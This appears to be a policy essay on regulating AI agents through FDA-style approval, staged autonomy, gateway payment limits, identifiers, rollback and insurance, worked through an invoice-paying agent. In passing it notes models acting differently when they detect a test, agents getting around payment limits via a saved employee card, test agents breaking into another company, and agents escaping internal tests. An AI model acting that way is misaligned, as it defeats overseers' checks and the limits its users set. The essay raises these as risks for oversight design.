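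The rest of the process was unlike an FDA device recall, which the agency can require only after it formally finds a danger and offers a hearing. The Commerce Department published no finding, and the letter restricted who could use the models instead of naming a defect to repair. The terms Lutnick described are promises about Anthropic's future conduct. Nobody outside the government and the company can tell whether the fault was serious or whether anyone fixed it.

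A recall would also normally cover other products with the same fault, but Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities. If Anthropic's account is accurate, attackers could have switched to a competitor's model, so the order did little to reduce the danger. The order also took Mythos away from allied governments that were using it to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. If Sacks's account is accurate, the order ended public access to a dangerous tool after three days and may have been worth the disruption.

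The June order resembles California's order barring Waymo from the freeways more than it resembles any device recall. Both orders took effect before anyone had a proven fix, and both companies had to satisfy officials before they could resume. But California acted under a permit system with published rules, named the danger and said what Waymo had to show. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* similarly criticizes the June order because no rules described how the government could switch off a model or what evidence it needed.

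Such an order works only for models that run on their developer's computers, because a developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The June actions also had little to do with reliability. The classified benchmark measures how well a model can attack computer systems, so a model that scores below the threshold could still delete a customer's database, and nobody would have to report it to a federal agency.

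## Which mechanisms could work for AI agents

Before the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, officials debated whether to approve AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. In early May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which developers would release models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Later that month the White House planned to sign a voluntary scheme instead, but it cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The order that President Trump signed in June ruled out licensing, and in July so did the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). But in October Geoffrey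 Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, called for an approval system (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026).

### Would drug-style approval suit AI?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe approval regulation as two linked powers. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. A company that skips the tests cannot sell. Even a profitable company has reason to behave well, because it will need approval for its next product. That incentive could be strong in AI, where a developer may want to release a new model every few months.

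In medicine, these powers depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. Regulators know what the product is and who makes it. They also know roughly what could go wrong, since researchers have studied harms such as liver damage for decades. They can see whether a trial took place, and few companies could develop and sell a drug in secret. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that advanced AI meets these conditions yet:

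- Customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and nobody has settled which changes make it a new product.
- The company that deploys a model may make risky decisions about it but lack the access and expertise to test it.
- Testers tend to try dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.
- Close oversight takes many people. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

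Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block them before they went on sale. Congress added premarket review in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as the science of testing improved. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and incident reports, and learn from them what to test. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could come first. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval for the most advanced models, but also recommends groundwork before any such regime begins.

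AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) distinguishes applications from the models they run on. Reviewers can judge whether an application is safe and effective for a stated use, but may never be able to list every harm a general model could cause. The institute also credits the FDA with making drug companies find out how their products work, and notes that the agency's power drops sharply once a product is on sale. By this reasoning, a regulator could require approval for an agent that sets insulin doses and leave the underlying model to other rules.

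Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that government approval would give false confidence because a language model, unlike a drug with its fixed chemistry, can fail in ways its developer did not predict. Lyons would rely on developers' own testing, backed by lawsuits. But if models are that unpredictable, developers' tests will miss failures too. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, also opposes approval but considers the informal American system worse in some ways, because the FDA at least follows an established process and must decide on technical grounds.

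### Does review cost more than it saves?

Lyons also objects that large companies can afford approval much more easily than new competitors can. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found some support for this by comparing types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less strict class with similar types that it had not. After a move from class III to class II, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140–315% and first-time entry by 600%. The largest increases in innovation came from smaller, less experienced firms. These percentages start from a low base, though. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, puts the rise in new devices at 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5.

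Serious adverse events did not rise significantly after these moves, but Fiedler describes the results as mixed and somewhat noisy, so they do not rule out extra harm. When the FDA moved devices from class II to class I, serious adverse events fell. Rogers attributes this partly to liability, because manufacturers could no longer defend themselves in court by saying they had met the class II requirements.

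*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) is more favourable to strict review. It examines coronary stents, the tubes that hold arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11, and stents sold in both places reached Europe ten months earlier. But American approval required much larger trials. European doctors' use of a stent became steadier while it was in an American trial, which suggests they were learning from the results. Doctors learned almost nothing from simply using stents, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome.

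Grennan and Town estimate that American testing requirements for stents were close to the best possible balance, and that Europe would have gained 3–7% in economic welfare by requiring more testing. The gain would be 15–18% in an extreme case where doctors learned as much from data collected after approval as from trials, at no extra cost.

The two studies are compatible because Rogers looked at established types of device whose faults were mostly known, whereas new stents differed in ways that only trials revealed. Agents resemble the stents in this respect, but developers replace each version sooner. Larger American stent trials took an extra nine months, and even the FDA's 112-day target for 510(k) decisions is too long for a model that its developer replaces every two months. Slow review would mostly certify obsolete versions, so fast automated tests and systematic data from early use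 are more promising for agents than long trials.

### When is it worth waiting?

Economists have modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come. A sector should switch when

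**extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if disaster strikes**

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes the damage from the disaster and the output that the old technology would have produced.

In the paper's example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8%. Half the sectors would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. With these figures, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Faster progress justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage, and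 because a short delay loses little when the eventual benefits are so large.

The inputs are illustrative, so the result is not a forecast. It also assumes that damage is large and adoption is hard to reverse. In sectors where damage is small, faster progress speeds up adoption. If η is zero, the right side of the inequality is also zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better.

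Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt a technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. Companies sometimes also adopt it in the wrong order, because the most profitable use may be one that endangers outsiders. A uniform tax would delay adoption in every sector but leave the order unchanged. A regulator can change the order by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making the riskiest sectors wait, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

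A third assumption is that people learn about harm at the same speed however many sectors adopt. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead uses a two-period model in which harm is more likely to come to light if more people use the technology. Gans compares the best rate of adoption in the first period with the best rate if nobody could learn about harm.

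| How people learn about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if it looks worthwhile, but perhaps faster if it does not |
| In a laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if it looks worthwhile |

If each use brings a benefit of $1 and a harmful technology does $4 of damage, adoption without learning makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period would reveal any harm, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%. (The January 2024 draft prints this threshold with a sign error, which would make it 61%.)

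Gans's argument for speed depends on someone measuring the results, and the stent study shows that people may learn very little from use alone. Learning also doesn't require everyone to adopt the product, because three thousand carefully checked uses provide the same evidence whether another three million go unchecked or never happen. A small, closely monitored release therefore provides most of the learning with much less exposure to risk.

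### An agent that pays invoices

The mechanisms from earlier cases are easier to compare when applied to one product. Suppose a software company sells an agent that pays invoices. One customer, a manufacturer, receives 2,000 invoices a month, worth $1,500 on average and $3 million in total. The agent checks each invoice against the order and pays it from the manufacturer's bank account. The seller has 50 customers of this size.

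The seller rents the underlying model from a developer that replaces it every two months, so each version pays about 4,000 of the manufacturer's invoices. Most errors are small, such as paying an invoice twice, but a criminal could steal $100,000 by sending a convincing invoice with new bank details.

### Testing each new model

**Equivalence to an earlier version.** The seller could show that each new version makes about as few errors as the last. This is much easier than comparing two hip implants, because both versions can process the same stored invoices in an afternoon. But small losses can add up over many versions, as they did with surgical mesh, where each product was compared with an earlier one. If a reviewer accepts any version whose error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points worse, a rate of 0.5% could reach 1.7% after twelve updates that all passed. The manufacturer would then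 have 34 wrong payments a month instead of ten.

Also comparing each version with the first approved one would stop this drift. The weakest point is the sample size required. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester using separate samples would need about 68,000 invoices for each version, or nearly three years of the manufacturer's invoices. Running both versions on the same invoices would reduce the number needed, and the seller could combine invoices from many customers.

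**Competency tests for a defined use.** The FDA has suggested competency tests for generative AI devices. A version for agents would first need a narrow job description, such as paying invoices that match an order from a supplier already on the customer's list. The tests would include duplicate invoices, altered bank details, payment systems that time out, and invoices containing hidden instructions to the agent. If the agent handled 3,000 difficult cases without an error, the rule of three would support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 1,000 on cases like these.

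If the manufacturer also lets the agent negotiate late fees, the test results are little evidence of how well it will do that work. A developer could also train a model on leaked test cases, or the model might behave differently when it detects a test. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* also describes doubts about the FDA's legal authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Paying invoices needs no professional licence, but agents that give legal or tax advice could raise a similar question.

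Reviewing six updates a year would overwhelm a regulator. The seller could instead agree with the regulator in advance on a **change plan**, like those the FDA authorizes for AI devices, with fresh test cases for each version. There is little evidence yet on whether such plans prevent harm.

The plan's main weakness is that it binds the seller, while the developer controls the model. If the developer switches off the old model on the day it releases the new one, the seller must choose between an untested agent and none. If the new version fails its tests, the seller needs the old one until the next arrives, perhaps two months later. A workable plan therefore requires the developer to keep each model available for at least one extra cycle. A small seller may lack the bargaining power to demand this.

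### Giving an agent authority in stages

Utah lets its acne prescriber work with less supervision as evidence accumulates, and California lets driverless taxis start in limited areas and then expand. An invoice agent could similarly begin by preparing payments for a clerk to approve, then pay invoices below $1,000 by itself, and later those below $10,000.

Frequent updates make this difficult. If every new model starts again at the first stage, the manufacturer needs six weeks to collect 3,000 reviewed payments, and the next model arrives two weeks later. If a new model keeps the stage the previous one reached, the evidence comes from software no longer in use.

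Sharing evidence between customers solves much of this problem. If the seller gives a new model to five of its 50 customers first, those customers' clerks can review 3,000 payments in nine days. A model that gets 1% of payments wrong would make about 30 errors among these, and the clerks would have a chance to stop each one. If all 50 customers received the model at once without review, it would make about 300 errors in the same nine days.

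Staged autonomy is weakest where it relies on human attention. To measure that attention, the seller could add a few deliberately wrong payments and count how many the clerk catches. If the clerk misses half of them, 3,000 approvals are much weaker evidence of the agent's reliability than they seem.

**Permission that expires.** Authority can also lapse on a fixed date unless the evidence arrives by then. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Germany's app list and the drug Makena show that a deadline is weak when an official or court must act to enforce it.

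Software can avoid that problem. The bank could issue the agent a digital key that lets it pay without approval for 30 days. If the seller has not supplied the results of the 3,000 reviewed payments by then, the key stops working. The agent could then still prepare payments for a clerk to approve. At two minutes each, approving 2,000 payments would take a clerk about 67 hours a month, less than half a full-time job.

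Losing this authority is less disruptive than losing the whole product, so a regulator or bank can enforce the deadline more easily. The extension is the weak point, because customers who have already dismissed their clerks will press for the key to be renewed without the evidence.

### Limits the agent cannot change

Limits like those on automated trading work even if nobody understands why the software failed. Agents have no single checkpoint, but many of their most damaging actions pass through a system that someone else controls, such as a bank, a cloud company or a business software platform.

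In the invoice example, the bank could refuse payments above $10,000, daily totals above $200,000, and transfers to any account a person has not confirmed by phone. The manufacturer normally pays about $143,000 each working day. A faulty model that paid every invoice twice would reach the daily limit on the first day, after about $100,000 of duplicates. Without the limit, the duplicates could reach $3 million if the manufacturer found the fault only when it checked its accounts at the end of the month. A cloud company could similarly wait three days before carrying out any request to delete a database, which would have protected PocketOS.

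Limits on an AI agent's payments must work automatically, as Knight Capital's failure showed, and must be tight enough to prevent large losses. An inspector could check them with a test payment.

Limits are least effective against harm that looks ordinary. An agent that overpays every invoice by 1% costs the manufacturer $30,000 a month without reaching any limit, and a rude email to an important customer has no dollar amount to check. An agent may also get around the limits, for example by using an employee's credit card saved in a browser.

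### Tracing failures to a model

An agent identifier is a code attached to an agent's actions in outside systems. It could name the seller, the model version and the customer responsible, with a digital signature that makes it hard to forge. Logs record more detail, including what the agent read, which tools it used and who approved its actions. The customer can keep the logs private unless an investigator needs them, but a bank that processes the agent's payments sees the identifier on each one.

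If twelve manufacturers made duplicate payments one morning, the bank could see that the same model version was responsible and warn the seller before any of the manufacturers noticed. Medical device identifiers serve the same purpose, but they help only when hospitals record them. An agent identifier can be attached automatically, which should make it more reliable.

An agent identifier still fails if the agent signs in with an employee's password, because the bank then sees only the employee. Banks could offer agents their own accounts with narrower rights, but companies will use these accounts only if they are convenient. The identifier's level of detail also matters. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can combine data on thousands of patients only because they all received much the same product. If every change of settings creates a new identifier, no version of an agent will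 have enough uses to analyze. If the identifier names only the underlying model, regulators will miss faults that a customer introduced.

**Incident reports with usage counts.** Incident reports on agents should include the number of uses, as Waymo's crash data and Australia's joint registry do. Suppose the seller reports 40 wrong payments among the 200,000 invoices its March model paid for all 50 customers, and ten among the 5,000 invoices its May model has paid for the first five customers. The May model has fewer reported errors, but its error rate is ten times as high.

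A seller can count payments automatically, so this requirement would be cheap to meet. Errors that nobody notices, such as paying a plausible invoice from a fake supplier, are harder to count. Customers would need to check a random sample of payments as well as report the errors they find. Companies may also avoid reporting their own failures, as Philips did. Reports from banks would help, because a bank has less to lose from reporting a mistake by someone else's agent.

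### Returning to the old model

A developer can restore an earlier model within hours, but Tesla's and Waymo's updates show that a quick fix may not work. A regulator could therefore ask for proof that a fix works before accepting it, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

Suppose the May model pays one in 200 invoices twice. The seller goes back to the March model the same day. Before the corrected version returns, it must process 600 new invoices of the kind that caused the fault and pay none of them twice. A version that still paid one in 200 twice would have about a 5% chance of passing. The test takes minutes, so requiring it need not delay a good repair much.

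Rollback does not recover money that has already gone to a criminal. It also fails if the old version has the same fault, or if the developer withdrew that version because of a security problem. Other software may no longer work with the old model. A regulator could require sellers to rehearse a rollback before each release, much as companies test whether they can restore a backup.

### Liability and insurance

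If an AI agent sends $100,000 to a criminal, at least four companies may share the blame. The manufacturer may have given the agent too much authority, the seller may have tested it badly, the developer may have changed the model, and the bank may have ignored a warning. The AI Now Institute considers the difficulty of establishing liability and causation a significant barrier. Logs would help establish what caused the loss. A legislature could also make the seller pay by default and let it recover money from whoever was responsible.

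Rogers found that the safety gains after deregulation were concentrated among larger firms. A small company may go bankrupt before paying for all the harm it causes, so the threat of a large judgment deters it less. This weakens Lyons's case for relying on lawsuits, because the small firms hurt most by the cost of approval may also be the least deterred by liability. It also suggests that regulators should not let sellers use an agent's approval as a complete defence.

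Compulsory insurance could fill part of this gap. If one payment in 1,000 goes wrong and nobody recovers the money, each customer loses about $36,000 a year, and the seller's 50 customers together lose $1.8 million. An insurer would charge less for an agent with a lower error rate, and could refuse to cover an agent that has no payment limits. The AI Now Institute describes insurers and doctors as a second line of defence in medicine, since they can reject a drug that regulators approved too easily.

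Insurance works best when losses are independent, but agents that share a model can all fail on the same day. If the faulty model made $100,000 of duplicate payments at each of the 50 customers, losses would total $5 million in one day, almost three times the expected loss for a year. If 1,000 other sellers used the same model in the same way, losses could reach $5 billion. Insurers may exclude such failures from their policies, which would remove the protection when customers need it most. Payment limits also help with this problem, because they cap how much an insurer can lose before someone stops the agent.

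### Customers who cannot do without the model

Withdrawing a model protects people from its faults but can disrupt everyone who relies on it. Londoño notes that the June order affected businesses around the world, not only Anthropic. If a court's filing system or a hospital's appointment service depends on a model, a sudden withdrawal could do more harm than a minor fault.

The least disruptive response for the manufacturer is to reduce the agent's authority, for example by having clerks approve its payments for a week while the seller repairs it. If the model itself must be replaced, the manufacturer needs another one that it has already tested, preferably from a different developer. This may still fail if thousands of companies switch at once and the second developer runs out of computing capacity.

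Regulators could require a company to have a tested fallback before it gives an agent essential work, and ask it to practise using the fallback once or twice a year. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, this reduces η, the chance of being unable to switch back. The expected loss from disaster is proportional to η, so halving η halves the loss to be weighed against the benefit of adopting. Keeping a clerk who can still pay invoices makes early adoption safer, even though it looks like a waste of money while the agent works.

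A regulator should also match the speed of withdrawal to the danger. Immediate withdrawal makes sense if criminals are using a model to break into banks. If a model gets too many invoices wrong, customers can have several weeks to switch to another product while payment limits contain the losses.

### Models that nobody can recall

Rollback and expiring permission are much weaker for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Carpenter and Ezell also expect the people who deploy these models to be harder to observe than a few large developers.

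Controls outside the model still work. A manufacturer's bank can refuse any payment above a set limit, whichever model requested it, and can require an identifier before it accepts automated payments. A cloud company that runs copies of a model for customers can stop offering a dangerous version. Businesses that deploy agents remain liable for the harm they cause, though criminals running private copies will ignore all of these rules.

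Developers cannot recall a downloadable model, which strengthens the case for testing it before release. Both economic models can recommend caution before an irreversible step like this. The case is stronger when the model is more dangerous. A model that makes mistakes with invoices needs little review, since customers can stop using it. If a model could help someone build a weapon, developers would have only the period before release to discover the problem.

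A seller that builds an invoice agent on an open-weight model can keep its own copy of the same version for years, and the developer can't replace it. This would make the agent easier to test and insure than one whose behaviour may change with every update.

### Models that never go on sale

A company may keep its most powerful model for its own use, and rules that apply at the point of sale would not cover it. If the model makes mistakes with the company's own invoices, the company bears the loss, so it has good reason to correct the model. But an unsold model can also harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's test agents broke into another company before they were a product.

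Drug law is a better precedent than device clearance here, because it covers experiments as well as sales. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug under study in the United States must have Investigational New Drug status. They also ask whether AI companies should need approval for large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centres where they keep powerful models. A regulator could start by requiring companies only to register internal tests in which an agent can reach outside systems and to report any escape.

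Enforcement would be difficult. Companies that rent out computing power may notice a very large training run, but a developer with its own data centre would have to report on itself, and more efficient training methods could make the largest runs unnecessary. Regular inspections, like those banks undergo, would be more reliable than voluntary disclosure, though they would require many experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Limits on what a model can access would help in the meantime, provided someone outside the project checks them.

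### How the mechanisms compare

In the table, transferability means how easily a regulator could adapt a mechanism to agents. Evidence means how strongly experience in any field shows that the mechanism reduces harm. Identifiers suit software well but have little evidence behind them. Trading limits have a better record, though in a setting where harm is easier to measure.

| Mechanism | Transferability to agents | Strength of evidence |
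|---|---|---|
| Equivalence to an earlier version | Medium, if testers also compare with a fixed standard | Weak, as mesh and hip implants show how safety can drift |
| Competency tests for a defined use | High for narrow agents, low for general ones | Weak to medium, with an uncertain link between device testing and recalls |
| Pre-agreed change plans | Medium, because developers must keep old models available | Weak, with little published on results |
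| Permission that expires | High for an agent's authority, medium for whole products | Medium, from German apps and accelerated drug approval |
| Staged autonomy | High, if customers share evidence | Weak to medium, from Utah's new pilot and California's permits |
| Limits at gateways | High for payments, medium for cloud systems, low for written advice | Medium to strong, from automated trading |
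| Identifiers and logs | High, except where agents use people's passwords | Weak, as standards for agents are still in development |
| Incident reports with usage counts | High for visible errors, low for hidden ones | Medium, from joint registries and driverless cars |
| Rollback with proof of remedy | High for models on developers' computers, very low for downloaded ones | Medium, from failed vehicle updates and California's permit powers |
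| Liability and insurance | Medium, because blame is hard to assign and losses may coincide | Medium for liability in devices, weak for insurance of agents |
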